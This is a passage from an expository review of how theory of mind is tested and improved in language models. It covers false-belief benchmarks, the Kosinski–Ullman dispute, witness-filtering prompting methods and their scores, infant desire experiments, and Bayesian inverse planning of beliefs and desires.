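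Psychologists distinguish cognitive theory of mind, which covers beliefs and knowledge, from affective theory of mind, which covers emotions and desires. Sclar and colleagues chose the cognitive kind because it suits computer-generated stories and its questions have unambiguous answers across cultures. That clarity depends partly on keeping the stories simple. When the researchers checked their data, a person who answered 100 questions about the bare lists of events agreed with the computed answers 99% of the time. After a language model turned the lists into natural prose, agreement on another 100 questions fell to 89%, probably because the rewriting introduced ambiguities. The researchers therefore used only the bare lists for testing.

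### The dispute over Kosinski's claim

A public argument about language models kept attention on false belief while these benchmarks were appearing. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in such models as a by-product of learning to predict text. His evidence came from 40 tasks, half with unexpected contents, like the Smarties tube, and half with a moved object. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 93% correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old.

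In the version Kosinski published in 2024, GPT-4, a stronger model, performed at about the level of six-year-olds (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written the tasks from scratch so that the models could not simply recall them from their training data. According to Kosinski, either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tasks do not measure it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) calls this choice controversial.

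Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist, rejected both options in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He thought the tasks could be valid for children and still prove little about a model. To show this, he made small changes to them. In one of Kosinski's tasks, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often passed an original task but failed the altered one, because it still attributed a false belief to the character.

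Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight variants that one model failed. He argued that a handful of failures cannot show how often models fail or that their successes are not real. This is a fair point about the numbers, but Ullman's examples still cast doubt on what a pass means. If a model gives the false-belief answer even when the character can see the truth, its correct answer to the original story may come from a familiar pattern.

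The altered tasks are true-belief questions, which some children who pass false-belief tasks also fail. The models' failures, like the children's, have several possible explanations. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study by Pi and colleagues that traced many of the models' mistakes on Ullman's tasks to poor knowledge of the physical world. The models did not infer that someone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. Those errors are therefore weak evidence about how well the models understand beliefs.

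Some of the debate went beyond false belief. A Microsoft team that tried out GPT-4 in 2023 included examples about emotions and intentions, and concluded that the model had "a very advanced theory of mind". In the same year, Max van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten and included questions about non-literal language. But Kosinski's claim rested on false-belief tasks, and the best-known objections used altered versions of those tasks.

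Many benchmark designers then responded to the dispute with more demanding belief tests. The Hi-ToM paper cites Kosinski's claim and concludes from its results that the claim is questionable, especially for higher-order theory of mind. Kim and colleagues designed FANToM partly to expose "illusory" theory of mind, where a model answers one question correctly but fails another that requires the same reasoning. These tests were a reasonable response to the claim and produced better evidence about whether models understand beliefs, but did not test whether the same models can recognise disappointment or a hint. Tong and colleagues, who designed CogToM to be broader, say most of the benchmarks that followed ToMi are still tied to false belief.

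### What the surveys counted

Three surveys show roughly how far this concentration went. Ma and colleagues reviewed 21 benchmarks in 2023, marked which of the seven ATOMS categories each one covers, and found an overwhelming focus on beliefs and intentions. Chen and colleagues did the same in 2025 for 13 benchmarks, mostly story collections from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the totals from their lists, and a benchmark can count towards several categories.

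| Category | Ma and colleagues (21 benchmarks) | Chen and colleagues (13 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 10 (48%) | 13 (100%) |
| Intentions | 11 (52%) | 5 (38%) |
| Desires | 4 (19%) | 4 (31%) |
| Emotions | 5 (24%) | 2 (15%) |
| Knowledge | 3 (14%) | 2 (15%) |
| Percepts | 5 (24%) | 3 (23%) |
| Non-literal communication | 3 (14%) | 1 (8%) |

Beliefs come second in the earlier survey because Ma and colleagues included a wider range of benchmarks, going back to 2010 and covering games, cartoons and simulated worlds as well as written stories. Five of the 11 benchmarks that cover intentions take place in a grid world or a 3D simulation. In a simulation, the designer can give a character a goal, such as reaching a particular object, and that goal is the correct answer to "what is this character trying to do?" Such simple intentions are therefore nearly as easy to generate as false beliefs,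 which may help explain why intentions are the other well-covered category.

Chen and colleagues concentrated on 13 tests that researchers give to language models. All 13 cover belief, and five cover only belief: ToMi, Hi-ToM, ToMChallenges, FANToM and Common-ToM, which draws on spoken dialogues.

The totals are approximate because a benchmark with one question in a category counts the same as one with a thousand, and because reviewers disagree about what belongs in each category. BigToM gets a mark for desires, although its questions are about beliefs or actions. Chen and colleagues list FANToM only under belief. The third survey, *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025), also lists it under knowledge, presumably because many of its questions are about who knows something.

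Sarıtaş and colleagues searched a preprint server for papers that mention both theory of mind and language models, added the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues had collected, and ended up with 58 papers. They report that most work so far has focused on false-belief tests, usually variants of the Sally-Anne and Smarties tasks, but they do not give a number. Of the 49 papers that ran experiments on language models, 39 scored the answers automatically, for instance by comparing them with a fixed key, and only ten used human experts. Only five went beyond text. Automatic scoring favours questions with one clear answer, which are easy to write about beliefs, although people can also write a key for multiple-choice questions about feelings.

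Newer benchmarks have improved the coverage. ToMBench, which is already in the table, covers every category except percepts, and CogToM covers all seven. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites TactfulToM, a 2025 benchmark about white lies. Adding CogToM and TactfulToM to the 13 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues listed raises the number that cover non-literal communication from one to three, and the number that cover emotions from two to at least three. At least 14 of the 15 would still test belief. Two additions can't replace a new survey, but they suggest that coverage of the other categories is growing from a very low level. Researchers may still use the belief tests more often, as psychologists did with children.

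### Emotion and sarcasm under other names

These figures may understate the work on emotion and non-literal speech, because they depend on how research is labelled. Language researchers have studied both for years, for example to improve dialogue systems, but have rarely described this as research on theory of mind. Ma and colleagues make this point themselves. Their survey concentrates on benchmarks that explicitly aim at theory of mind or at inferring hidden mental states, so it leaves out much of the work on emotion and figurative language.

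The number of emotion benchmarks in a survey depends on which datasets it counts as tests of theory of mind. SocialIQA, released in 2019 like ToMi, asks about people's motives and emotional reactions in everyday situations. Maarten Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on both datasets. The model fell more than 30% behind people on SocialIQA and answered only 55–60% of ToMi's questions about mental states correctly. The survey by Ma and colleagues includes SocialIQA, but the later one by Chen and colleagues, which concentrates on newer benchmarks and those widely used to test enhancement methods, does not. Chen and colleagues also leave EmoBench, a 2024 test of emotional understanding, out of their count, mentioning it only as a test of emotional intelligence, which they treat as a separate ability. Sarıtaş and colleagues do include it. If Chen and colleagues had counted SocialIQA and EmoBench,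 their total for emotions would have been four instead of two.

The reply is therefore partly right, and the shortage of material on emotions and non-literal speech is less severe than it appears from the table. But not all of that material tests theory of mind. A program can label "I'm furious" as angry from the word "furious" alone, without using any information about what happened to the speaker or what they wanted. Kim and colleagues' standard excludes such cases, because a test meets it only if no simpler process can produce the right answer. Their example of a failure is recognising joy from laughter, which may require only telling one sight from another. Some belief benchmarks also fail this standard, including those that a model can pass by learning which hiding place usually goes with which question.

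The label also affects which datasets get used, because researchers who want to show that they have improved a model's theory of mind look for datasets with that name. *Think Twice* (2023), which proposes one such improvement, names only two existing reading-comprehension datasets, ToMi and BigToM, for the abilities it aims to test.

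## Why methods for improving models mostly track who saw what

*Think Twice* proposes SimToM, a method that removes from a story everything a given character does not know about. Three other prompting methods from 2023 and 2024, SymbolicToM, PercepToM and TimeToM, also sort a story's events by who witnessed them. This focus follows from the benchmarks, because the answer in a moved-object story depends on which events a character witnessed, so a method that tracks witnesses should raise the score.

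### Four methods on one story

The differences between the methods are easiest to see on a second-order question. The table below records who witnesses each event in the earlier story, in which Ben moves the cake while Nadia is out.

| Time | Event | Does Ben witness it? | Does Nadia witness it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben and Nadia are in the kitchen, and the cake is in the fridge | Yes | Yes |
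| 2 | Nadia leaves | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Ben moves the cake to the cupboard | Yes | No |
| 4 | Ben leaves | Yes | No |
| 5 | Nadia comes back and sees the cake in the cupboard | No | Yes |

The question is again where Ben thinks Nadia will look for the cake, and the answer is the fridge.

**SimToM** uses two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events Ben knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the test question. The method is based on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position. Here Ben knows about events 1 to 4, so the method removes only Nadia's return. The model still reads that the cake went into the cupboard and has to infer that Nadia missed the move. SimToM is better suited to first-order questions. If the story stopped at event 4 and the question was where Nadia will look, the method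 would keep only events 1 and 2, which mention only one hiding place, the fridge.

*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced **PercepToM**, a method with three steps. The model lists who perceived each sentence, a simple program keeps the sentences that the target character perceived, and the model answers from those. Choosing the target is difficult when the question is second-order. Filtering for Ben keeps the move to the cupboard, while filtering for Nadia keeps her return, when she sees the cake in the cupboard. Chen and colleagues say that choosing the target character in complex questions remains a challenge.

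**SymbolicToM** comes from Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. It keeps separate graphs for what Ben believes, what Nadia believes, what Ben thinks Nadia believes, and so on, plus one for the real situation. Each graph links people, objects and places by relations such as "is in". For every new sentence, the program does the following:

1. It finds the existing relations that the sentence contradicts.
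2. It asks a language model to describe the new state, such as "the cake is in the cupboard", and adds this to the graph of the real situation.
3. It identifies the witnesses, who are the characters connected to the new fact in that graph. In these stories, that means the people in the same room.
4. It deletes the outdated relations and updates each belief graph whose characters all witnessed the event.

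Event 3 changes the graph of Ben's beliefs, and event 5 changes the graph of Nadia's. Neither changes the graph of what Ben thinks Nadia believes, because Ben and Nadia were not together for either event. The program retrieves that third graph, collects the sentences it was built from and prompts the model with a simpler question, "Where is the cake?" The answer is the fridge. However, the number of graphs grows quickly. With n characters and nesting up to order m, there can be nᵐ graphs, so five characters and fourth-order questions could require 5⁴ = 625.

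**TimeToM**, the work of Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeToM*, numbers the events and has the model list which ones each character is aware of. For nested questions, an additional tool finds the times that both characters share:

T(Ben) = {1, 2, 3, 4}

T(Nadia) = {1, 2, 5}

T(Ben) ∩ T(Nadia) = {1, 2}

Ben could observe what Nadia was learning only while they were together. The tool therefore replaces the question with a first-order one, "Where will Nadia look?", restricted to times 1 and 2. The model receives this reasoning as feedback on its first answer and answers again. A third-order question works the same way with three sets of times.

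### What the methods achieved

All four methods produced large gains, which their inventors measured mainly on ToMi, BigToM and FANToM. The table compares some of these results with the same model's results when it answers directly.

| Method | Model and questions | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymbolicToM | GPT-3, all ToMi questions | 54% | 92% |
| SimToM | GPT-4, all ToMi questions | 66.5% | 87.8% |
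| SimToM | GPT-3.5, BigToM false-belief questions | 41% | 70.5% |
| PercepToM | GPT-4 Turbo, ToMi false-belief questions | 78% | 100% |
| PercepToM | GPT-4o, FANToM false-belief questions | 1.7% | 56.6% |
| TimeToM | GPT-4, all ToMi questions | 66.5% | 96% |
| TimeToM | GPT-4, ToMi second-order questions | 65.5% | 94.5% |

The FANToM scores are low partly because a model gets credit only if it correctly answers five types of question about the same piece of information. Where a model already did well, the methods added little. TimeToM left GPT-4 at about 97% on BigToM. PercepToM raised GPT-4o's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 90.4% to 91.5%, whereas telling the model to think step by step raised it to 98.7%.

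These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are old. In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tried SimToM on three newer but small open models. On Hi-ToM, the benchmark of deeply nested beliefs, no model's score changed by more than two percentage points. But this version left the full story in the second prompt and told the model to rely on its notes about what the characters knew. It therefore tested whether such notes help, rather than whether it helps to remove the events a character missed.

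### Why filtering works so well on moved objects

Chen and colleagues observe that all four methods first identify what the target character perceived and then have the model answer from a shortened story. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reduces a scene even further, to a graph that records where each character believes the object is when they leave and who was still there to see them leave.

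Removing the events a character missed is enough for most moved-object stories. In Nadia's story, the question about her false belief then becomes an ordinary reading question about where the cake is in the remaining text, and the model can answer it without representing her belief as false.

The SimToM paper tested how much perfect filtering would help by having four paid people do the filtering. When GPT-3.5 used their filtering instead of its own, its score on false-belief questions rose from 81% to 96% on ToMi and from 70.5% to 96% on BigToM.

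Removing events a character did not perceive from the story seems to help models more than identifying those events. Jung and colleagues found that eight models identified who perceived each piece of information with average accuracies of 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANToM. But when they gave Llama 3 70B the full story and a correct list of who perceived what, it answered only 32% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly. When they also removed what the character had not perceived, it answered 98% correctly. The researchers compare the difficulty to a weakness in inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information.

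Even a perfect filter can lower a model's score or leave it low. In the same experiment, Llama's score on true-belief questions fell from 81% to 68% when the researchers shortened the story. On FANToM's false-belief questions, GPT-4o reached only 57% with correct labels and filtering, and Claude 3 Sonnet reached 6%. Conversations evidently pose difficulties that filtering does not remove, although the strict scoring also lowers these scores.

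Working out who saw what can also require knowledge of the world. Sclar and colleagues showed 20 people a ToMi story in which Ethan goes from the front yard to the kitchen before Oliver moves an object out of a basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% gave the answer marked correct, that Ethan thinks the hat is still in the basket, but only 20% gave the equivalent answer when he moved an apple to a pantry. A pantry is probably in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple arrive.

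People also draw conclusions about events they did not witness. Suppose the question were where Nadia thinks Ben will look for the cake. The times they share are still 1 and 2, so the shared-time rule gives the fridge as the answer. But Nadia left Ben alone with the cake and came back to find it in the cupboard. She would probably guess that he had moved it and expect him to look there.

*Think Twice* recognises that taking a character's perspective in real life often means adding information. In its two benchmarks the narrator knows everything, so taking a perspective means hiding information instead. The researchers also tried SimToM on 30 questions from CosmosQA, a collection of questions about everyday texts. One question was why a blogger's romantic interest had not replied to a message. GPT-3.5 correctly suggested that this person might have been busy with schoolwork, although the post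 mentioned studying only in passing. In other cases the model invented details, including one whole premise that was absent from the question.

### The same filter on a want, a feeling and an ironic remark

Now suppose that Tom, Ben and Nadia are in the kitchen and all three see everything that happens. Ben eats the last slice of cake. Nadia watches him, takes an apple, smiles and says, "You're always so thoughtful, Ben." A filter based on what each person witnessed removes nothing from this story, whichever person the question is about.

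| Question | What the filter keeps | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nadia want the cake? | She saw Ben eat it and took an apple | Whether she likes cake, and whether the apple was her first choice or a substitute |
| How does she feel? | She smiled | Whether losing the cake matters to her, and whether she has a reason to hide it |
| What does she mean by her remark? | Her exact words, which everyone heard | Whether she is praising Ben or complaining about him |

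The answers depend on one another. If Nadia was looking forward to the cake all day, she is probably annoyed and the remark is probably ironic. If she dislikes cake and Ben ate it so she wouldn't have to finish it, she may be thanking him. A reader chooses between these interpretations using knowledge of Nadia, Ben and how people behave, which a list of who saw what does not provide.

Knowing who saw what still helps with some of these questions. If Ben ate the cake while Nadia was out, she could not be annoyed about it until she found out. If Ben thought she did not know, he would also be unlikely to take her remark as a complaint. The filter can rule out some feelings and meanings, but it cannot show which of the remaining ones is right.

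SymbolicToM's graphs represent only beliefs about the state of the world, not opinions. When a ToMi story includes a distractor such as "Ella likes the suit", Jung and colleagues label it as something only Ella perceives, because she does not tell anyone. This label would let a model look up whether Ella likes the suit, but it would not help the model infer a preference the story doesn't state. Sclar and colleagues say their work concerns beliefs and knowledge, although they think the principle of keeping a separate record for each person could extend to emotions and desires.

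Even when a story states a character's preference, a model has to combine it with events to work out the character's attitude. In one story from OpenToM, a benchmark that includes questions about attitudes, Amir likes scarves and watches Diego put one in a donation bin. The model has to say whether Amir's attitude to this is negative, neutral or positive. Amir saw everything relevant, so filtering out events he didn't see does not help. The three small models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* answered between 35% and 47% of such questions correctly without any special method, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

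The focus on belief that Chen and colleagues report extends beyond these four methods. Their table compares seven methods by the highest order of question each had been tested on and by whether it requires fine-tuning (further training on examples), but has no column for the kind of mental state. ToM-LM, one of the other three, trains a model to translate stories into a formal logic that a separate program can check. The clearest exceptions are BIP-ALM and LIMP, which also infer goals by reasoning backwards from people's actions.

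### SimToM beyond belief questions

If filtering by access helps mainly with beliefs, SimToM should raise scores on belief questions and do little for other questions. *UniToMBench* (Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The researchers tested five models with and without SimToM on questions from ToMBench, which covers most of the seven ATOMS categories, and on 1,025 scenarios of their own. The table gives some of the ToMBench results, with the score without SimToM first.

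| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs (main task) | 89.5% → 79.5% | 72% → 67% | 70.8% → 65.2% |
| Discrepant desires (people who want different things) | 95% → 55% | 50% → 50% | 95% → 85% |
| Hidden emotions | 76.3% → 76.3% | 66.3% → 66.3% | 75% → 68.8% |
| White lies | 65% → 80% | 72.5% → 72.5% | 70% → 65% |
| Humour | 77.5% → 90% | 85% → 67.5% | 80% → 72.5% |
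| Faux pas | 64.8% → 70.7% | 73.8% → 65% | 53.6% → 50% |

The results do not fit the prediction. Thiyagarajan and colleagues conclude that SimToM improved the understanding of false beliefs, but in their figures all five models scored lower on the main false-belief task with SimToM. They also conclude that it improved the detection of irony and hidden emotions, but GPT-4o's scores on both did not change. The two open models, Gemma and Llama 3 8B, did worse with SimToM in every category.

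GPT-4o's false-belief results differed by question type. Its score on first-order questions about an object's location, the kind for which SimToM works best, rose only from 96% to 97%. On second-order location questions it fell from 88% to 76%, which is consistent with the problem of filtering for only one person. But it also fell from 81% to 67.5% on first-order questions about unexpected contents. Thiyagarajan and colleagues suggest that asking a model to adopt a viewpoint can lead it to overcomplicate simple questions and invent beliefs.

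Some of the changes may be noise. The researchers used a setting that makes models' answers partly random, and some categories seem very small. All the scores on discrepant desires are multiples of five, so that category probably had about 20 questions. In that case, GPT-4o's fall from 95% to 55% is a difference of eight answers. The comparison gives no good reason to expect SimToM to help with desires or emotions, but it is also weak evidence that the method helps only with beliefs.

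### Training and whether it carries over

Training changes the model itself, so in principle it could produce a more general improvement than a prompt. The early evidence was discouraging. Sclar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, after which it answered 98.5% of ToMi's questions correctly. They then rearranged the same kinds of events into three new types of story and asked only about beliefs:

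| Type of story | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief stories joined together | 37% | 51% |
| Three active characters | 39% | 68% |
| One object moved between four containers | 57% | 32% |

The training helped with two types and made the model worse at the third. It scored far below 98.5% on all three, which means that much of what it had learned did not carry over even to other belief questions.

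More recently, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tested a method that trains a model briefly before each question. It gives the model up to four related questions with their answers, makes three small adjustments to a set of added parameters, and asks a new question. It then undoes the adjustments. The researchers used Hi-ToM, OpenToM and two other benchmarks:

- DynToM follows two characters through five scenes and asks about their beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions, and how these change.
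- SimpleToM has two-sentence stories about people who lack some information. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. The model has to say whether she knows, predict whether she will pay for them, and judge whether paying was reasonable.

| Questions tested | Related questions used for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
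| Hi-ToM | Locations and nested beliefs in the same story | 41.4% → 54.4% | 40.7% → 40.7% | 32.6% → 47.3% |
| OpenToM | Attitudes and beliefs in the same story | 42.5% → 43.1% | 40.5% → 40.5% | 35.6% → 36% |
| DynToM | Beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in the same set of scenes | 19.7% → 20.7% | 35.7% → 35.4% | 13% → 13.2% |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | Behaviour in a similar scenario | 28.9% → 37.1% | 50.7% → 55% | 69.6% → 71.4% |
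| SimpleToM, judgement | Behaviour in a similar scenario | 26.2% → 26.4% | 74% → 74.5% | 3.1% → 5.3% |

The only large gains were on Hi-ToM, for two of the three models. There were almost no gains on the benchmarks with a wider range of mental states, but these differ from Hi-ToM in other ways too. DynToM, for instance, requires a model to follow changes across several scenes, so its results do not show that reasoning about emotions or intentions is harder to train than reasoning about beliefs.

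SimpleToM offers a closer comparison, because Mary's ignorance explains both what she will do and why it is reasonable. Training on a behaviour question raised Llama's behaviour score by about eight points but barely changed its judgement score.

The gains on Hi-ToM may also come partly from hints. An answered question about a story can reveal where an object is or what a character believes, and so help with the next question. The researchers tested this by putting answered questions in the prompt, without any training. Llama scored 60.3% on Hi-ToM when the answered questions came from the same story but only 42.5% when they came from other stories, close to its original 41.4%. The examples seem to have helped mainly by giving Llama information about the story.

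Showing a model an example of one kind of question could lower its score on another kind. On SimpleToM, adding an answered behaviour question to the prompt raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 66%, but its score on judgement fell from 26.2% to 14%. Qwen's behaviour score rose from 50.7% to 60.5%, while its judgement score fell from 74% to 45.4%.

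## What belief questions miss about desires, goals and intentions

Most belief questions supply the character's desire, so a model can answer them all correctly without working out what anyone wants.

### Desires, goals and intentions

A goal is more specific than a desire but, unlike an intention, does not require commitment. Suppose Nadia wants something sweet. Cake, chocolate or a biscuit would satisfy that desire. Eating the cake in the fridge is a goal, a particular outcome she might pursue, and it becomes an intention once she decides to do it. She can want to eat the cake and also want to save it for a guest, but she cannot sensibly intend to do both.

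An observer who sees Nadia walk to the fridge may correctly guess that her goal is to fetch the cake but be wrong about the desire behind it. She may be hungry, or she may want to clear some space. When she finds the cake gone, she will look for something else to eat if she is hungry but be pleased if she only wanted the space.

Researchers do not always distinguish goals from intentions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably for the place a walker has committed to reaching. The paper follows the belief-desire-intention model, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work. In this model, people form intentions from their desires and beliefs, then act on those intentions.

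The ATOMS list divides the understanding of desires into four abilities:

- **Discrepant desires:** recognising that two people can want different things. Tom wants crisps and Nadia wants cake.
- **Multiple desires:** recognising that one person can have several desires, at the same time or one after another. Nadia wants cake now and will want tea afterwards.
- **Influence on emotions and actions:** predicting what people will do or feel from what they want. Nadia will go to the fridge, and will be disappointed if it is empty.
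- **Desire-action contradiction:** explaining why people act against a desire they have expressed. Nadia says she loves cake but turns down a slice, perhaps because only one is left and Ben has not had any.

### Broccoli and crackers

The best-known test of discrepant desires is the one in which toddlers hand an adult the food she seems to like. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave it to 81 infants aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. It went as follows:

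1. The infant had 45 seconds to taste raw broccoli and Goldfish crackers. More than nine in ten preferred the crackers.
2. The experimenter tasted both foods. She smiled and said "Mmm!" at one, and made a disgusted face and said "Eww!" at the other.
3. She held out her hand exactly midway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

The infant couldn't tell from the experimenter's hand which food she meant, so had to infer it from her earlier reactions. She had shown half the infants that she liked the crackers, which infants usually liked too, and the other half that she liked the broccoli.

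| Age | Shared nothing | Gave the right food when she liked crackers | Gave the right food when she liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 68% | 72% | 12.5% |
| 18 months | 30% | 76% | 69% |

The last two columns leave out infants who shared nothing. Most of the younger infants who shared gave the experimenter crackers, whichever food she had shown she liked. The older ones usually gave her the food she liked, even when it was crackers, so most were probably not giving broccoli just to keep the crackers for themselves.

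Six of the 18-month-olds offered food and then pulled it back, but only when it was food that both they and the experimenter liked. Repacholi and Gopnik took this as a sign that these infants knew what she wanted and were reluctant to part with it.

Refusals to share made some of the samples very small. Only eight of the 14-month-olds shared anything when the experimenter liked broccoli, and seven of them gave crackers. In the older group, infants younger than about 18.3 months gave the wrong food half the time when the experimenter liked broccoli, as they would by guessing, while those above that age did so only 8% of the time.

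In *Learning to reason about desires*, Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) repeated the harder condition with 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months. Fifteen gave the experimenter the food she liked, 34 gave the other food and six gave nothing. This replicates the younger infants' failure, but the study included no 18-month-olds, so it does not show whether the older infants' success would replicate.

Doan and colleagues then tried to teach the 40 infants who had failed. Half watched two adults who liked different toys, and half watched two who liked the same ones. Immediately afterwards, seven of the 20 infants in each group gave the right food. The next day, 15 of the 20 who had seen the adults disagree did so, compared with seven of the 20 others. The researchers had predicted a difference on both days but found it only on the second, so the result needs repeating with more infants.

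The idea behind the training came from *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014), which treats children as drawing rational conclusions from what they see people choose. An infant may begin by assuming that everybody likes the same things, because this is simple and often true. The infant has good reason to assume that each person has their own tastes only after seeing repeated disagreements.

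How much an infant has to understand to pass is less clear. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) argue that a child needs to understand desires as subjective only when two desires conflict. In their example, two people are deciding whether a cat should eat a piece of broccoli or a cracker. One wants it to eat the cracker, and the other wants it to eat the broccoli. If desirability were simply a fact about an outcome, the cat eating the cracker would have to be both good and not good. An observer can make sense of this only by thinking of the outcome as good from one person's point of view and bad from the other's. The desires in Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment don't conflict, because the experimenter can have broccoli while the infant has crackers.

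Schuenemann and colleagues (2022) contrast the view that children understand desires before beliefs with a "symmetry" account, in which an understanding of desires as subjective develops together with an understanding of beliefs. If the symmetry account is right, desire tests look easy partly because most of them avoid conflicting desires.

### Why one action reveals neither belief nor desire

The experimenter made her tastes obvious. Usually an observer sees only what somebody does, and the same action can come from different combinations of belief and desire. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how they combine. For a belief b, a desire d and an action a:

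P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b) × P(d)

The left side is the probability that somebody has that belief and that desire, given what they did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The right side multiplies the probability that a person with that belief and desire would act this way by the probabilities of the belief and the desire before anybody saw the action. Multiplying P(b) by P(d) assumes that the belief and the desire are independent. For example, it assumes that people who love coffee are no better informed about opening hours than people who love tea.

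Suppose somebody walks past a café known for its coffee. Coffee lovers and tea lovers are equally common, and the person thinks the café is closed with probability 0.2. A coffee lover who thinks it is open walks past with probability 0.1. Everyone else walks past with probability 0.9.

| Prefers | Thinks the café is | Probability beforehand | Chance of walking past | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
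| Coffee | Open | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Coffee | Closed | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Tea | Open | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Tea | Closed | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.58, and the two for tea lovers add up to 0.45, so the chance that the person is a tea lover is 0.45 / 0.58, or about 0.78. What the action reveals about the person's desire depends on their belief. If we were certain they thought the café was open, the chance would be 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If we were certain they thought it was closed, the chance would stay at 0.5, because coffee lovers and tea lovers would be equally likely to walk past.

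Learning what the person desires also changes what an observer should infer about their beliefs. Walking past raises the chance that the person thinks the café is closed from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.58, or about 0.31. If the observer then learns that the person loves coffee, the chance rises to 0.09 / 0.13, or about 0.69. If the observer instead learns that the person loves tea, it falls back to 0.2, since a tea lover would probably have walked past anyway. These numbers illustrate Jonathan Bennett's 1978 point that an observer needs to assume something about desires to infer beliefs, and vice versa.

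How to help also depends on which explanation is correct. A friend should tell the coffee lover that the café is open and tell the tea lover where to find a good pot of tea.

Moved-object stories don't require this inference because they state what Sally wants and describe what she saw. The solver only has to deduce what she believes and use that, with her stated desire, to predict what she will do. Some questions in BigToM, the benchmark that a language model wrote from templates, require the solver to infer a belief from an action, but they also state the desire.

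### How people infer both at once

People make such joint inferences readily. In 2011 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied these inferences with short animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Food trucks can park in two spots, and a building hides one spot from where the student starts. In one animation the student sees a Korean truck in the nearer spot, walks past it and looks behind the building. The student sees a Lebanese truck parked there and goes back to the Korean truck.

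Viewers tend to conclude that the student was hoping for a third truck, selling Mexican food, that never appears. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. The walk makes sense only if the student wanted something else and thought it might be behind the building. Viewers therefore infer both a desire for something absent and a belief that turned out to be false.

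Baker and colleagues modelled these judgments by inverse planning, which uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from what somebody did to the beliefs and desires that would have made it a sensible plan. In a larger 2017 version of the study, they extended this to what the student could see. The models predicted people's average ratings well, but the researchers had to build the campus, the trucks and the possible desires into them by hand.

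What a choice shows about someone's preferences also depends on what else they could have chosen. A 2010 study by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues suggests that preschoolers take this into account. Someone who picks only toy frogs from a box of mostly ducks probably likes frogs, but may have no preference if the box contains only frogs. The model of Lucas and colleagues accounts for both this finding and the infants' behaviour with broccoli.

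### Programs that reason backwards from actions

Researchers have since combined inverse planning with language models, which can supply some of the knowledge that Baker and colleagues entered by hand. In 2024, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced one of the first such methods, BIP-ALM, together with a benchmark, MMToM-QA. Each question in the benchmark comes with a video and a text about a person looking for things in a simulated home. According to Chen and colleagues, the questions are about either beliefs or goals, and each offers two answers, one much more likely than the other.

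BIP-ALM turns the video and the text into a list of states and actions. It then uses a language model to estimate how likely the observed actions would be under each proposed combination of goal and belief. Suppose a woman opens a fridge that contains milk, closes it and walks to a cupboard. That would be odd if she wanted milk, so a combination with that goal gets a low probability. The same actions would be unsurprising if she wanted crisps and thought they might be in either place.

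A related method, LIMP, deals with two people at a time. Haojun Shi and colleagues designed it for their benchmark MuMA-ToM, whose questions are about what each person believes, what they are trying to do to the other, and what they think the other's goal is. If Ben moves Nadia's book to her desk, he may be helping or hindering her, depending on where he thinks she wants it. An observer therefore has to consider Ben's belief about Nadia's goal before judging Ben's own goal. Chen and colleagues point out that MuMA-ToM covers only three such social goals, and that both benchmarks use synthetic household videos.

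Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, went further with a system named LIRAS. A language model reads the instructions and the pictures and writes a small formal model of the situation, including what the character might want or believe. A separate program then does the Bayesian inference. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the action that serves them best:

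P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

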